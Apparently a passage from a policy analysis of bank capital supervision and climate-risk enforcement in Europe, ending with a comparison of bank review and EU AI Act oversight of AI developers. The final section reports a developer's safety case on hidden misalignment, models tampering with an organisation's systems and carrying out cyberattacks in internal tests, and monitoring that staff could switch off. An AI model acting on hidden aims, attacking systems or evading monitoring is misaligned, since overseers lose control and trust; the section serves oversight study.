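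About four fifths of Belgian firms borrow from only one bank. De Jonghe and colleagues added these firms to their analysis by comparing firms of similar size in the same industry and district. The estimates stayed about the same size, but some were no longer statistically significant.

### British lending before the financial crisis

Aiyar and colleagues looked more directly at why supervisors set the requirements they did. They studied the individual capital ratios that British supervisors set for 104 banks between 1998 and 2007. The ratios ranged from 8% to 23%, and the data include 132 changes. The FSA based its decisions mostly on a bank's organisation, systems and reporting, and paid little attention to its business model. This weakened its supervision of Northern Rock, but it helps researchers because the FSA was less likely to be reacting to a bank's lending. Changes in loan losses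 explained only about 1% of the variation in requirements.

The study has no data on individual firms, so it estimates demand for each bank's loans from employment growth in the sectors the bank lends to. If a bank does 60% of its business lending in construction and 40% in retail, and jobs grow by 2% in construction and not at all in retail, its demand measure grows by 1.2%. After controlling for demand, Aiyar and colleagues found that a one-point increase in a bank's requirement reduced the growth of its lending to non-financial companies by a total of 5.7 to 8 percentage points over the quarter of the change and the next three. A bank that would have expanded its lending by 10% would instead have expanded it by 2% to 4.3%.

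Banks with above-average headroom cut their lending growth by about 12 percentage points, and those with less headroom by about 8, although simple arithmetic suggests that more headroom should protect borrowers. Aiyar and colleagues suspect that banks that would struggle to sell new shares keep more headroom for safety and try to rebuild it when the requirement rises. The gap between the two groups is only weakly significant, but it is a reason not to treat unused capital as capital the bank doesn't want.

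Foreign banks' branches in Britain followed their home countries' capital rules, so the FSA's requirements didn't apply to them. When competing British banks faced higher requirements and cut lending, these branches lent more to companies, replacing about a third of the lost credit.

The period contains no recession, so the results may not apply to one. When a bank turns down a loan in a boom, it gives up good business and a rival is keen to lend instead, but neither may be true in a recession.

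### Danish banks with capital to spare

In Denmark each bank calculates its own capital need every quarter under the supervisor's guidelines, and the result becomes its requirement. This is closer to a binding ICAAP than the Belgian or British systems are. *Time-varying capital requirements and disclosure rules* (Imbierowicz, Kragh and Rangvid, 2018) examines 1,652 changes in these requirements at 128 banks from 2007 to mid-2014.

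The banks had, on average, about nine percentage points of headroom above their capital requirements. When the requirement rose by one point, the actual ratio rose by only 0.19 points and headroom shrank by the other 0.81. A bank with €18 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets could raise its ratio that much by cutting its risk-weighted assets to about €99 billion. Danish banks raised their ratios by moving towards loans with lower risk weights, without changing their total lending or capital.

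The banks reacted differently when the requirement fell. A cut of a quarter of a percentage point was associated with a 3.24% increase in loans to companies. It is hard to attribute all of this increase to the cut, because a bank with nine percentage points of headroom could already lend more. A Danish bank's calculated capital need falls when its risks decline, which is also when it is likely to see better customers. The study controls for conditions that affect all banks in a given period, but not for loan demand at each bank, so some of the increase probably reflects recovering business.

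The rules also changed during the period, which let Imbierowicz and colleagues compare strict and lenient enforcement. Until 2012, a bank that breached its requirement lost its licence unless it restored its capital quickly, usually within a weekend. From 2013, it faced closer monitoring and limits on dividends instead. After that, banks stopped adjusting their capital ratios when their requirements changed, so their headroom rose or fell by the full amount of the change. The lenient period in the data lasts only six quarters, all during a recovery, so other causes are possible. Still, it makes sense that banks would react more strongly to a requirement when breaching it could close them.

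Danish banks have had to publish their capital requirements since 2010. The final version of *Time-varying Capital Requirements and Disclosure Rules* found that publication made no measurable difference to how banks responded to the requirements, but this finding isn't very robust. An earlier draft with the same title reported that banks reacted more strongly once the requirements were public. It also reported that higher requirements modestly reduced lending, which the final version did not find. Since the same data can support either conclusion, the ECB has little reason to expect much from publishing its add-ons.

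### How much lending a percentage point costs

Converted to an increase of one percentage point, the estimates for lending to companies look like this:

| Country | Effect on lending growth | Over what period |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 5.7 to 8 points lower | One year in total |
| Belgium, if the bank lets its headroom shrink | 0.13 points lower | Each quarter |
| Belgium, if the bank keeps its headroom | 0.26 points lower | Each quarter |
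| Denmark | No clear effect | The same quarter |

Even over four quarters, the larger Belgian figure is only about one point, less than a fifth of the lowest British estimate. The two aren't fully comparable because the British estimates cover all of a bank's lending to non-financial companies, including new customers. The Belgian figure covers only credit to firms that already borrow from the bank, much of it under contracts the bank can't change at short notice.

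Other research hasn't narrowed the range of estimates. Imbierowicz and colleagues cite a French study in which one point of extra capital reduced lending by 10%, and a study of large European banks in 2012 in which it lowered loan growth by 1.2 points. In another British study they cite, one point of extra capital reduced the growth of commercial property lending by 8%, of other company lending by 4% and of mortgage lending to households by 1%. Banks seem to cut back first where risk weights are high.

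There is therefore good evidence that higher requirements tend to reduce lending to companies, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The effect also may not matter much for the economy. De Jonghe and colleagues call the effect on total company lending fairly small, and euro-area add-ons rarely change by a full percentage point. Even on the highest estimate in the table, the usual change of under 5 basis points a year would alter a bank's loan growth by less than half a percentage point.

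### Whether higher requirements make banks safer

The evidence on risk is more mixed. Moving into assets with lower risk weights makes a bank safer only if the weights are accurate, and the weights on mortgage securities were inaccurate before 2008. The Danish banks took on assets with lower weights when their requirements rose, but they also ended up closer to breaching those requirements. Imbierowicz and colleagues conclude that the overall effect on resilience isn't entirely clear.

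Banks can also report higher capital ratios without becoming safer. Suppose the bank with €12 billion of capital has been deducting a doubtful €1 billion asset, and its national authority lets it stop. Its capital rises to €13 billion, but it can absorb no more losses than before. *Supranational Rules, National Discretion* (Gropp, Mosk and colleagues, 2020) found that after the European Banking Authority made large banks raise their capital ratios in 2011, the banks used leeway in the definition of capital to report higher ratios, without a matching increase in shareholders' money and without reducing their risks. They did so most in countries where a shortage of credit seemed likely, which suggests that national authorities allowed it to protect lending.

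American studies disagree about whether higher capital requirements make banks more cautious. *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny in the EU-wide stress test* (Kok, Müller and colleagues, 2021) describes two of them. In one, stress-tested banks became more cautious and charged more for loans, apparently because they had to hold more capital. In the other, higher requirements made banks take more risk, presumably to earn back the extra cost, and closer supervision partly offset this. If that is right, the same stress test both encouraged and discouraged risk-taking, and researchers need to separate the effect of the capital requirements from that of the closer supervision.

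### What extra attention from supervisors does

In the United States, geography helps with this because the Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, each with its own supervisors. A bank of a given size may rank among the largest in one district but much lower in another. According to Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog, the five largest banks in a district get 15% to 50% more supervisory hours than banks of similar size outside the top five in their own districts.

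*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) compared banks that got more supervisory attention with similar banks elsewhere. The closely supervised banks' share of bad loans was 15% to 25% lower, which would mean about 1.5% to 1.7% of loans if the typical share were 2%. Their profits also fluctuated less. The paper estimates that 20% more supervisory hours improved a bank's safety as much as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital would have, and few supervisors ever raise a single bank's requirement by that much.

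The banks' profits weren't lower, and their growth wasn't clearly slower. This is the best evidence against bankers' frequent claim that intrusive supervision holds back lending. It isn't conclusive, because the largest bank in a district may also have first choice of local borrowers, which would make its loans safer regardless of how many examiners it had. Hirtle and colleagues controlled for market share and several other signs of such an advantage, but acknowledge they can't rule it out.

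Studies of inspections, which both Hirtle and Kok and their colleagues summarise, mostly agree. Rezende and Wu found that more frequent mandatory examinations of US banks led to smaller loan losses and higher profits. Bonfim and colleagues found that after an inspection, a bank was less likely to refinance "zombie" firms, which survive only because their bank keeps lending to them. Many of those firms then defaulted, so supervision did reduce lending in this case, but to borrowers unlikely to repay. Kandrac and Schlusche found that when supervisors' offices closed, banks made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital.

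None of this means that attention is enough by itself, as the failure of Credit Suisse shows.

### Scrutiny in the European stress test of 2016

In the 2016 European stress test, banks projected their own losses in a common scenario, and ECB staff challenged the projections over several months. Kok and colleagues had unusually detailed data on these challenges, and measured how many points were in dispute, how long each discussion lasted and how much it could change the result.

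Kok and colleagues measured risk by risk-weight density, which is risk-weighted assets divided by total assets. From 2015 to 2017, it fell by about 4.2 percentage points more at tested banks than at untested ones. The shipbuilding bank, with €35 billion of risk-weighted assets and €100 billion of total assets, has a density of 35%. A fall to 30.8% would raise its capital ratio from 20% to nearly 23% without any new capital. A lower density may not mean that a bank is taking less risk, because the bank can lower it by changing its models as well as its loans. But the results were similar with other measures of risk, including Moody's estimates of the probability of default.

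The effect was stronger where supervisors had asked more questions. Density fell by 5.6 points more in the more heavily scrutinised half of the tested banks than in the other half, according to a World Bank blog post on the study. The more heavily scrutinised banks hadn't been riskier to begin with. Banks whose capital guidance went up because of the test didn't reduce their risk more than others, and neither did those whose detailed results became public. The version published two years later, by Kok, Müller and colleagues (2023), adds that scrutiny worked only at banks with a strong risk management culture.

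The comparison between tested and untested banks is weak because the ECB tested nearly all the large banks it supervises, so the untested banks were much smaller. The result held when Kok and colleagues dropped the biggest tested banks and the smallest untested ones. But *The Effects of the EBA's Stress Testing Framework on Banks' Lending*, which covers 282 European banks from 2006 to 2018, finds higher credit risk at tested banks, along with cuts in some types of lending. That period includes the euro crisis, when large banks in southern Europe were in serious trouble regardless of testing, so these results may reflect which banks were tested more than what testing did. The comparison within the tested group avoids this problem and is more convincing evidence for scrutiny.

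### Scrutiny without a capital charge

The clearest test of whether scrutiny works without a capital charge is the ECB's 2024 exercise on cyberattacks. The ECB announced in March 2023 that it would examine how well banks could recover from a cyberattack, and the following year it had 109 banks answer 395 questions. It also required 28 of them to restore critical systems from backups while supervisors checked. The ECB said the results wouldn't directly affect any bank's Pillar 2 guidance (P2G), and it didn't publish results for individual banks.

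*Disciplining digital risk* (Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) used data from 2020 and 2021 to estimate how much each bank would be expected to spend on cybersecurity, given its characteristics, and labelled those with comparatively low spending "laggards". After the announcement, the laggards increased their investment by 81% relative to the other banks. Almost all of the increase came from laggards that supervisors followed up with intensively. Those that received little attention did not change their investment significantly.

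Some catching up would be natural anyway, since a bank that spends little in one year may have put off a large project until the next. Abidi and colleagues found no sign that the laggards had begun to catch up before the announcement, which makes this explanation less likely. The study also doesn't measure whether higher spending helps banks recover faster from an attack.

Supervisors' findings also went into each bank's SREP, and serious weaknesses could lead to a higher P2R later. So banks respond to close examination even without an automatic capital charge, at least when the examiner has the power to impose a charge. Nobody has tested in this way how they respond when the examiner lacks that power.

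Climate stress tests have had less effect. *Transparency and Real Effects of Climate Stress Tests for Banks* (2025) finds no change on average. Banks that had already committed to climate goals moved towards shorter loans, which let them reconsider a borrower sooner, while the other tested banks moved towards longer ones. Some high-risk borrowers switched to less committed and less tightly regulated lenders. In the cyber exercise, by contrast, the banks that had done the least beforehand responded the most. This may be because a supervisor can see within hours whether a bank has managed to restore its systems, whereas a loan exposed to climate risk may look sound for many years.

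## Climate risk as a test of risks that are hard to measure

The ECB expects banks to treat climate change as something that can worsen their existing risks, above all the risk that borrowers don't repay, rather than as a new kind of risk. Climate therefore belongs in the ICAAP and the SREP like any other source of losses. But nobody can estimate climate losses with much confidence, and supervisors have had to decide what to ask of banks in the meantime.

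### Flooded houses and expensive carbon

Physical risk comes from extreme weather and gradual changes in the climate. Suppose the shipbuilding bank has lent €100 million against riverside houses worth €125 million. In normal times it can sell a defaulter's house and recover the whole loan. Then a flood halves the value of the houses, and a tenth of the owners stop paying. The bank now has €10 million of bad loans secured on houses worth €6.25 million, so it loses €3.75 million.

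Insurance can prevent such losses, but coverage is often too low. Insurers covered only €4.5 billion of the €11 billion of damage from the 2024 floods in Valencia, according to *Good practices for advancing climate and nature-related risk management* (Elderson, 2026). After the 2021 floods in Germany's Ahr valley, they covered €13 billion of €51 billion.

Transition risk comes from the move to an economy that emits less carbon. Suppose a steel company that supplies the yards makes a profit of €15 million a year and emits 200,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the price of emitting a tonne rises by €100 and the company can't charge its customers more, its costs rise by €20 million and it starts losing money. The bank may then lose the money it lent the company, even if the weather causes no damage.

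### Why the usual methods struggle

A bank normally estimates extreme losses from past ones. The shipbuilding bank may have records of only one serious flood, and even a long record would understate the danger because floods are becoming more frequent. It may have no records of a sudden jump in the carbon price. Lambert (2024), in *Supervisory changes to assess bank risk and calculate capital add-ons a positive*, an analysis for the rating agency Scope, mentions the lack of both historical data and established models.

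Climate risk also plays out over longer periods than banks' capital assessments cover. Economic capital usually covers one year and a capital plan at least three, while a mortgage can run for 25. The ECB's first climate stress test of banks included scenarios that ran to 2050. Much of the damage in the scenario without new climate policies came after that date, so the ECB moved damage from 2050–2080 forward to 2040 and 2050, as its *2022 climate risk stress test* (2022) explains. This brought later damage into the test, but a bank can't use the results to work out how much capital it needs next year.

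Transition risk also depends on what governments decide. Economic capital at a 99.9% confidence level should cover a carbon price shock with a one in 500 chance of happening this year, but not necessarily one with a one in 2,000 chance. A bank can't tell from historical data which of the two it faces. In *Interview with Bloomberg* (ECB, 2026), Elderson said the ECB had never stated how likely its scenarios were, although he thought a disorderly transition was becoming more likely "by the day".

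Even so, 70% of large euro-area banks in 2022 expected climate or other environmental risks to matter within their three-to-five-year planning horizon.

### What the ECB found in 2022

The ECB began in November 2020 by publishing a guide on how it expected banks to manage and disclose these risks. In early 2021 it asked banks to compare themselves with the guide, and none came close to meeting all of its expectations.

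The following year, the ECB and national supervisors did their own review of 107 large banks and 79 smaller ones. *Walking the talk* (ECB, 2022) reports that 96% of the large banks had blind spots, such as assessing flood risk for mortgages in one country but ignoring other hazards and other countries. The gaps were major at most of these banks. None of the 21 banks that had reported no material exposure had looked thoroughly at its main risks and portfolios.

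Supervisors found that 55% of the large banks had written policies that they had not put into effect. Some banks declared the relevant customers out of scope or ignored available information when making loans. The ECB sent each bank a list of shortcomings, with about 25 on average.

The stress test took place in the same year and had three parts. In the first, 104 banks answered questions about their own methods. About 60% had no framework for climate stress tests, and only 20% considered climate risk when granting loans, according to the ECB (2022). The second part examined how much banks earned from industries with high emissions, which accounted for more than 60% of their interest income from non-financial companies.

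In the third part, 41 banks estimated total losses of about €70 billion from a sharp rise in the carbon price over three years, a severe flood, and a drought with a heatwave. Bloomberg's *ECB's First Climate Test Sees Up to $71 Billion Hit to Banks* (2022) attributes €17 billion of this to drought, heat and floods, which leaves about €53 billion for the carbon price.

The ECB said the total significantly understated the risk. It covered only a third of the banks' exposures, and the scenarios didn't include a recession. Even in the scenario with a sudden rise in the carbon price, the EU economy grew by 7.4% over three years instead of 10.5%. Supervisors also didn't correct the banks' own calculations, and the climate shocks hardly changed the results of many of the banks' credit models. A low loss estimate from a model that doesn't account for a higher carbon price is weak evidence of how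 risky the loans are.

### Deadlines, decisions and two penalties

In November 2022 the ECB (2022) gave every bank a timetable. The table shows the latest dates the ECB generally allowed and how many banks it later threatened with periodic penalty payments in a binding decision.

| Deadline | What the bank had to do | Decisions threatening penalties |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Classify its climate and environmental risks and assess their effect on its business | 22 |
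| End of 2023 | Include them in its governance, strategy and risk management | 9 |
| End of 2024 | Meet all remaining expectations, including those on the ICAAP and stress tests | 1 |

The first task, called a materiality assessment, corresponds to the list of risks that any ICAAP starts with. A bank that doesn't know which of its mortgages are on a flood plain can't set a limit on them or allocate capital to them.

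Two banks missed even the extended deadlines for this assessment.

| | ABANCA (Spain) | Crédit Agricole (France) |
|---|---|---|
| Binding decision | 1 December 2023 | 8 February 2024 |
| New deadline | 31 March 2024 | 31 May 2024 |
| Days late | 65 | 75 |
| Penalty | €187,650 | €7,551,050 |
| Announced | 10 November 2025 | 13 February 2026 |

The ECB (2025) penalised ABANCA for not sufficiently assessing and documenting which climate and environmental risks were material. Central Banking's *ECB fines Spanish bank for not complying with climate rules* calls the penalty the first over environmental requirements of this kind. The ECB (2026) penalised Crédit Agricole for the same gap. The penalties were about €2,900 a day for ABANCA and €100,700 a day for Crédit Agricole, a much larger bank. The ECB considers a bank's daily turnover and the seriousness and length of the breach when it sets the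 amount.

Neither amount would worry the bank's shareholders, and the ECB announced each penalty more than a year and a half after the deadline. The threat of a penalty seems to have mattered more than the amount, since 20 of the 22 banks that received such a decision about the first deadline delivered in the extra time. In February 2026 the ECB was still assessing the banks that had missed the second and third deadlines.

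### How little capital is involved

The ECB said in 2022 that its climate work had affected the supervisory review (SREP) scores of a "small number" of banks and, through those scores, their Pillar 2 capital requirements. Nearly three years later, Patrick Amis, a senior ECB supervisor, said that climate had influenced scores in "a few cases", according to Insurance Journal's *ECB Amends Bank Capital Reviews to Reflect Extreme Weather Risks* (2025). Neither statement gave the size of the effect in basis points.

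By a rough calculation, the effect could be small. If poor management of climate risk worsened the shipbuilding bank's governance score by half a grade, the simple average of the four elements would worsen by an eighth of a grade. At Oprica and Bobeică's rate of about 27 basis points of P2R per grade, that would add 3.4 basis points, or €12 million for a bank with €7 billion of capital.

The possible losses are much larger. In an analysis published in November 2025, the ECB estimated that the cost of the transition would lower banks' CET1 ratios by 74 basis points, and that extreme floods would lower them by another 77. For the shipbuilding bank, the combined loss would be about €530 million. The bank's existing buffers are meant to absorb such losses. But the ECB found that the banks most exposed to climate losses may not be the ones that look weakest in the ordinary stress test, so guidance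 based on that test could miss them.

Part of the effect may be hidden, because the ECB doesn't treat climate as a separate risk. A supervisor worried about riverside mortgages would raise the score and the add-on for credit risk, and outsiders would see only the total P2R.

### Why supervisors asked for process first

The ECB ruled out any direct effect of the 2022 stress test on P2G before it had the results. In *ECB's climate stress may impact capital requirements*, Koranyi quotes Andrea Enria, then chair of the ECB's supervisory board, as saying the main outcome would be "qualitative recommendations".

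The ECB had good reason to wait because the data were unreliable. Banks often estimated their customers' emissions from industry averages, and different banks reported different emissions for the same company. A capital charge based on those figures could have differed between two identical loans because the banks had bought their data from different providers.

If the ECB had charged capital for whatever climate risk a bank reported, it would also have penalised the wrong banks. In the 2022 review, banks that used numbers and looked ahead were more likely to conclude that their climate risks were material, so they would have faced higher charges than banks that had not assessed their risks. Requiring every bank to do the assessment first removes some of the advantage of not looking.

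Capital may not be the best remedy for distant risks. If the shipbuilding bank expects the river to flood more often in 20 years, it can offer shorter mortgages on nearby houses, require insurance or lend a smaller share of each house's value.

Still, the ECB expects banks to put a conservative figure in the ICAAP even when data are missing, and it does not hold itself to the same standard. By the same logic, supervisors could set a small, provisional add-on for banks with large and poorly understood exposures, and lower it when a bank produces better evidence. The add-on would be crude, like the figure banks have to put in their ICAAPs.

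### Real assessments or more documents?

The ECB's own measure of progress shows a dramatic improvement. Elderson (2025), in *Banks have made good progress in managing climate and nature risks*, compares banks' practices with the standards of 2022:

| Level of practice | 2022 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% |
| Basic | 54% | 17% |
| Emerging | 18% | 22% |
| Leading | 3% | 56% |

Every bank now includes climate in its stress tests, up from 41% in 2022. More than 90% consider themselves materially exposed to climate and environmental risks, up from half in 2021. The timing fits the deadlines, and so many banks probably would not have moved so quickly without them. Extreme weather and new disclosure laws may also have contributed, and there is no group of similar banks without deadlines for comparison.

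The table is less impressive than it looks, because a practice counts even if the bank applies it to only some of its loans. If the shipbuilding bank had an excellent flood model for one town and nothing for the rest of the coast, it could still count as "leading". Elderson, who has led the ECB's work on climate, acknowledges this and adds that banks don't always fully consider mortgages, which are a large part of their business.

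Banks have made the least progress on the ICAAP, where they should turn the assessment into a capital figure. By mid-2025, three quarters of banks didn't cover all their material climate and nature risks in it, and only a third explicitly included climate in their capital plans. The ECB had asked for full integration by the end of 2024, yet it issued just one decision threatening penalties over that deadline. It evidently enforced a lower standard, which Elderson calls the "foundational elements". A bank could avoid a penalty with a basic framework, even one that left out much of the risk.

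In 2022 there was plenty of evidence for the view that banks' work on climate risk was mostly paperwork. Elderson (2022) wrote in *Banks need to be climate change proof* that most banks' strategy documents were full of references to climate change, but few banks had actually changed where their revenue came from. Some banks had policies for risky customers but exempted notorious polluters from them. Others ignored warnings from their own specialists. These banks would fail the test that applies to any ICAAP, which is whether the bank uses it to make decisions.

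Some banks have since gone well beyond that. Elderson's 2026 examples include banks that estimate how a higher carbon price would change a customer's accounts and feed the result into its credit rating. Others map their exposures to individual buildings, or work out how long a flood would close a factory and how much revenue the factory would lose. A bank that does this for the steel company could charge it more or lend it money for a cleaner furnace. But the ECB selected these examples as good practice, so they don't show what a typical bank does. About two thirds of the banks that have assessed risks from the decline of nature, such as water shortages, don't yet systematically link the results to any action.

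The deadlines made banks find out more about their exposures, which is useful even without a reliable price for the risk. The evidence that the deadlines changed lending is much weaker. The study of climate stress tests in the previous section found no change on average, and the ECB hasn't updated its figure of 20% for the share of banks that considered climate when granting loans. An update would be better evidence of changed lending than the share of banks with a leading practice. Elderson himself wrote in May 2026 that methods for measuring physical and nature-related risks were "still in their infancy" and that banks were very likely underestimating the risks.

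### Britain, the EU and the United States

Britain also made its climate expectations for banks more specific in December 2025, when the PRA replaced those it had issued in 2019. According to Katalysys' *Evolving Climate Risk Expectations for UK Banks (SS5/25 via PS25/25)*, the PRA previously asked banks in general terms to make climate part of their risk management. It now expects them to have defined processes and controls for climate-related credit risk over the whole life of a loan, including the danger of lending too much in one place. Banks should also use scenarios to examine how climate shocks could affect financial markets, for example if prices that normally move independently fell together.

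The EU's revised Capital Requirements Directive now requires banks to plan for the risks of the transition to a low-carbon economy, and requires supervisors to check those plans. The EBA's guidelines on environmental, social and governance risks set out the details. Each bank sets its own long-term objectives and has to show that it could cope with different paths the transition might take. The rules don't prescribe how fast it must cut the emissions it finances. The ECB planned informal talks with banks through 2026 and a more formal assessment in 2027. Separate EBA guidelines on environmental scenarios take effect in early 2027, as do the revised SREP guidelines.

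In the United States, by contrast, the Federal Reserve and the two other main federal bank regulators withdrew their climate principles in October 2025, two years after issuing them for banks with more than $100 billion of assets. They argued that existing standards already require banks to manage all their material risks, and that separate principles could distract banks from other risks. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, had said that climate wasn't "something that we are spending a lot of time and energy on".

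In principle, the American argument is close to the ECB's view that climate change only worsens existing risks. An American bank with €100 million of riverside mortgages is still supposed to know how a flood would affect them. But a general duty to manage all material risks doesn't achieve much if the bank decides which risks are material and nobody checks. Europe had this duty before 2020 too, and in 2019 fewer than a quarter of euro-area banks had considered how climate change and the loss of nature affected their risk management.

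### The question of mandate

Critics object that parliaments, not bank supervisors, should decide how quickly a country gives up fossil fuels and who bears the cost. If a supervisor asks extra questions and requires more paperwork for every loan to a coal company, banks may stop making such loans, and an unelected official will have imposed a policy that the legislature considered and rejected. A supervisor who takes on a political cause may also lose the independence needed to be strict about everything else.

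Elderson replies that the ECB takes pandemics, wars and tariffs into account without making health, defence or trade policy, and that it treats climate the same way. He also opposes lower capital requirements for green loans, because a discount wouldn't reflect risk. His opposition makes the reply more credible, since a supervisor who mainly wanted to speed up the transition would probably welcome the discount.

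ECB officials don't always stick to this position. Amis said the shared goal would be for banks to finance the transition, not simply to leave the industries that need the money. The shipbuilding bank might well become safer if it stopped lending to the steel company, and a supervisor concerned only with the bank's safety would have little reason to object.

The ECB's enforcement has been narrower than such remarks suggest. ABANCA and Crédit Agricole paid penalties for not properly assessing a risk by a set date, and the ECB didn't tell either bank to stop lending to anyone. Both could challenge their penalties before the EU's Court of Justice. The objection would be much stronger if the ECB set a capital charge for lending to particular industries, because it would have to decide how likely governments are to act against those industries.

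## How the EU AI Act's review of AI developers compares with bank review

Like Europe's bank supervisors, the European Commission has to judge how well firms assess risks that nobody can measure properly. Under the AI Act, an EU law of 2024, developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models must themselves assess the dangers of their models. The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. As under Pillar 2, the firm makes the first assessment and a public authority reviews it. But the Commission has different tools, and it has had four months to use them, compared with the ECB's 12 years.

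### Safety frameworks, safety cases and risk reports

A safety framework lists the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and sets the level at which each one becomes a concern. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. One of its thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic thinks this may become a problem once progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed to it.

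A safety case is an argument about particular models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains one about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. One of the argument's eight numbered claims is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. Four supporting claims draw on experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, how Anthropic trained the current models, and its tests of them. Another claim is that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even if such misalignment does exist.

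This structure lets a critic challenge one step at a time. Suppose there is a 2% chance of hidden misalignment, and safeguards would stop it from causing a catastrophe 60% of the time. The remaining risk is 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.8%. A critic who accepts the safeguards figure but puts the chance of hidden misalignment at 10% gets 4%, and both sides know that they disagree only about hidden misalignment.

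A risk report applies the framework to all of a developer's important models at a given date. Anthropic issues one every three to six months. Its August report is 186 pages long and covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. In August the company also raised one of its risk estimates from "very low" to "low". The estimate concerns models that tamper with the systems or decisions of an organisation they work in. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic made the change because its models had recently carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

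The risk report is the closest equivalent of an ICAAP, since the firm itself produces it regularly and it covers many risks. But it states its conclusions in words such as "low" rather than as an amount of capital, as an ICAAP does.

### What a developer writes, and for whom

Articles 51 to 56 of the AI Act contain the rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes systemic risk if a developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train the model, according to the law firm Steptoe. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, for example after a warning from a panel of scientists. The training threshold is a crude measure of danger, as the €30 billion asset threshold is of how closely the ECB should watch a bank, but developers can tell in advance whether they will exceed it.

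Under Article 55, a developer's main duties are to test its model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and hacking. These duties are broad principles, roughly as Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommended in *From Principles to Rules* for a field where safety practices are still new. They warned that detailed rules can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. They also wanted regulators to watch closely how developers apply the principles, which takes staff and expertise that regulators mostly lacked.

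The details are in the safety and security chapter of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission reports that most of the relevant developers have signed. A developer that hasn't signed must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The code is a little like an ECB guide in that a firm may depart from it but must then explain why.

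| What the developer writes | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Notification that a model meets the criteria for systemic risk | Within two weeks of meeting them, or of knowing that it will | The Commission |
| Safety framework | Within five business days of adopting or updating it; the developer reviews it at least once a year | The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules |
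| Model report | By the time the model goes on the market; at least every six months after that for the most capable models, with some exceptions | The AI Office |
| Report of a serious incident | Within two days for a severe disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Technical documentation on training and testing | The developer keeps it up to date | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |

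The model report is partly a safety case. The developer has to justify its view that the remaining risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Describing those conditions resembles a bank's reverse stress test. If a developer argues that its model is safe because the model can't plan a long cyberattack, it should say which test result would show that this has changed.

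A bank draws up its own list of risks, but Samwald and colleagues name four that every signatory must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. Developers must also look for other risks. The fixed list makes it harder for them to leave out an awkward subject, but it also makes it easier to neglect the search for risks that aren't on it.

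Most of this material never becomes public in full. Signatories publish summaries where needed to manage the risks, and may remove sensitive details. Outsiders can't read banks' ICAAPs either, but they can see the capital add-on that results from the review.

### Pillar 2 and the AI Act side by side

| | ECB review of a large bank | Commission review of an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the first assessment? | The bank | The developer |
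| Who reviews it? | A supervisory team assigned to the bank | The AI Office |
| What is the unit? | The whole firm | Mainly the model; the code adds the firm's framework and its allocation of responsibility |
| How often? | Every year, with monitoring in between | Reports follow releases and updates; the Act sets no annual review |
| What can the authority see? | Standard reports, internal documents and, through on-site inspections, the firm at work | Documents and information it requests; the model, through an interface or its source code |
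| Is there a score? | Yes, for each element and overall | No |
| What can it do short of a sanction? | Order improvements, require capital or liquidity, limit dividends or business | Hold talks, request compliance or safeguards, restrict or withdraw a model |
| What are the sanctions? | Penalties, including periodic ones, and loss of the licence | Fines |
| Can the firm object? | Yes, by commenting on a draft, requesting an internal review or going to the EU's courts | Yes, by replying to preliminary findings before a fine or going to the EU's courts |

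Whether a review covers a single model or the whole firm matters because many dangers come from the firm. If a developer's staff can switch off its monitoring, every model it runs is less safe, regardless of the findings in each model's report. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an estimate that major releases come about every 110 days. They argue that assurance about a single model goes out of date fastest, because users find new ways around its safeguards, while assurance about governance lasts longer and costs less.

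The code addresses governance to some extent. Its eighth commitment requires a developer to make somebody responsible for checking how it manages risk, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. But Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance covers developers' governance as a whole or their compliance with their own frameworks. Outside experts mostly test particular capabilities and safeguards. A bank would be in a similar position if auditors valued its shipbuilding loans but nobody checked whether the board knew about them.

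The lack of a score is harder to fix, because there is no agreed way to measure a model's safety. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that a model may do well on a benchmark only because training taught it to do well on that benchmark. Cotra also worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before there are standard claims to verify. The ECB's scores depend on judgement too, but supervisors can first compare a bank with 100 others. The AI Office has only a handful of developers to compare, and they don't report their risks in the same form.

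The two authorities also need different grounds for acting. A bank supervisor can raise a capital requirement without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Under the AI Act, the Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. That standard is hard to meet while evaluation methods are unsettled.

### The Commission's powers and the first investigations

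Developers had to comply with the rules from August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask the developer to make changes. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, it can fine a developer that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer for withholding information.

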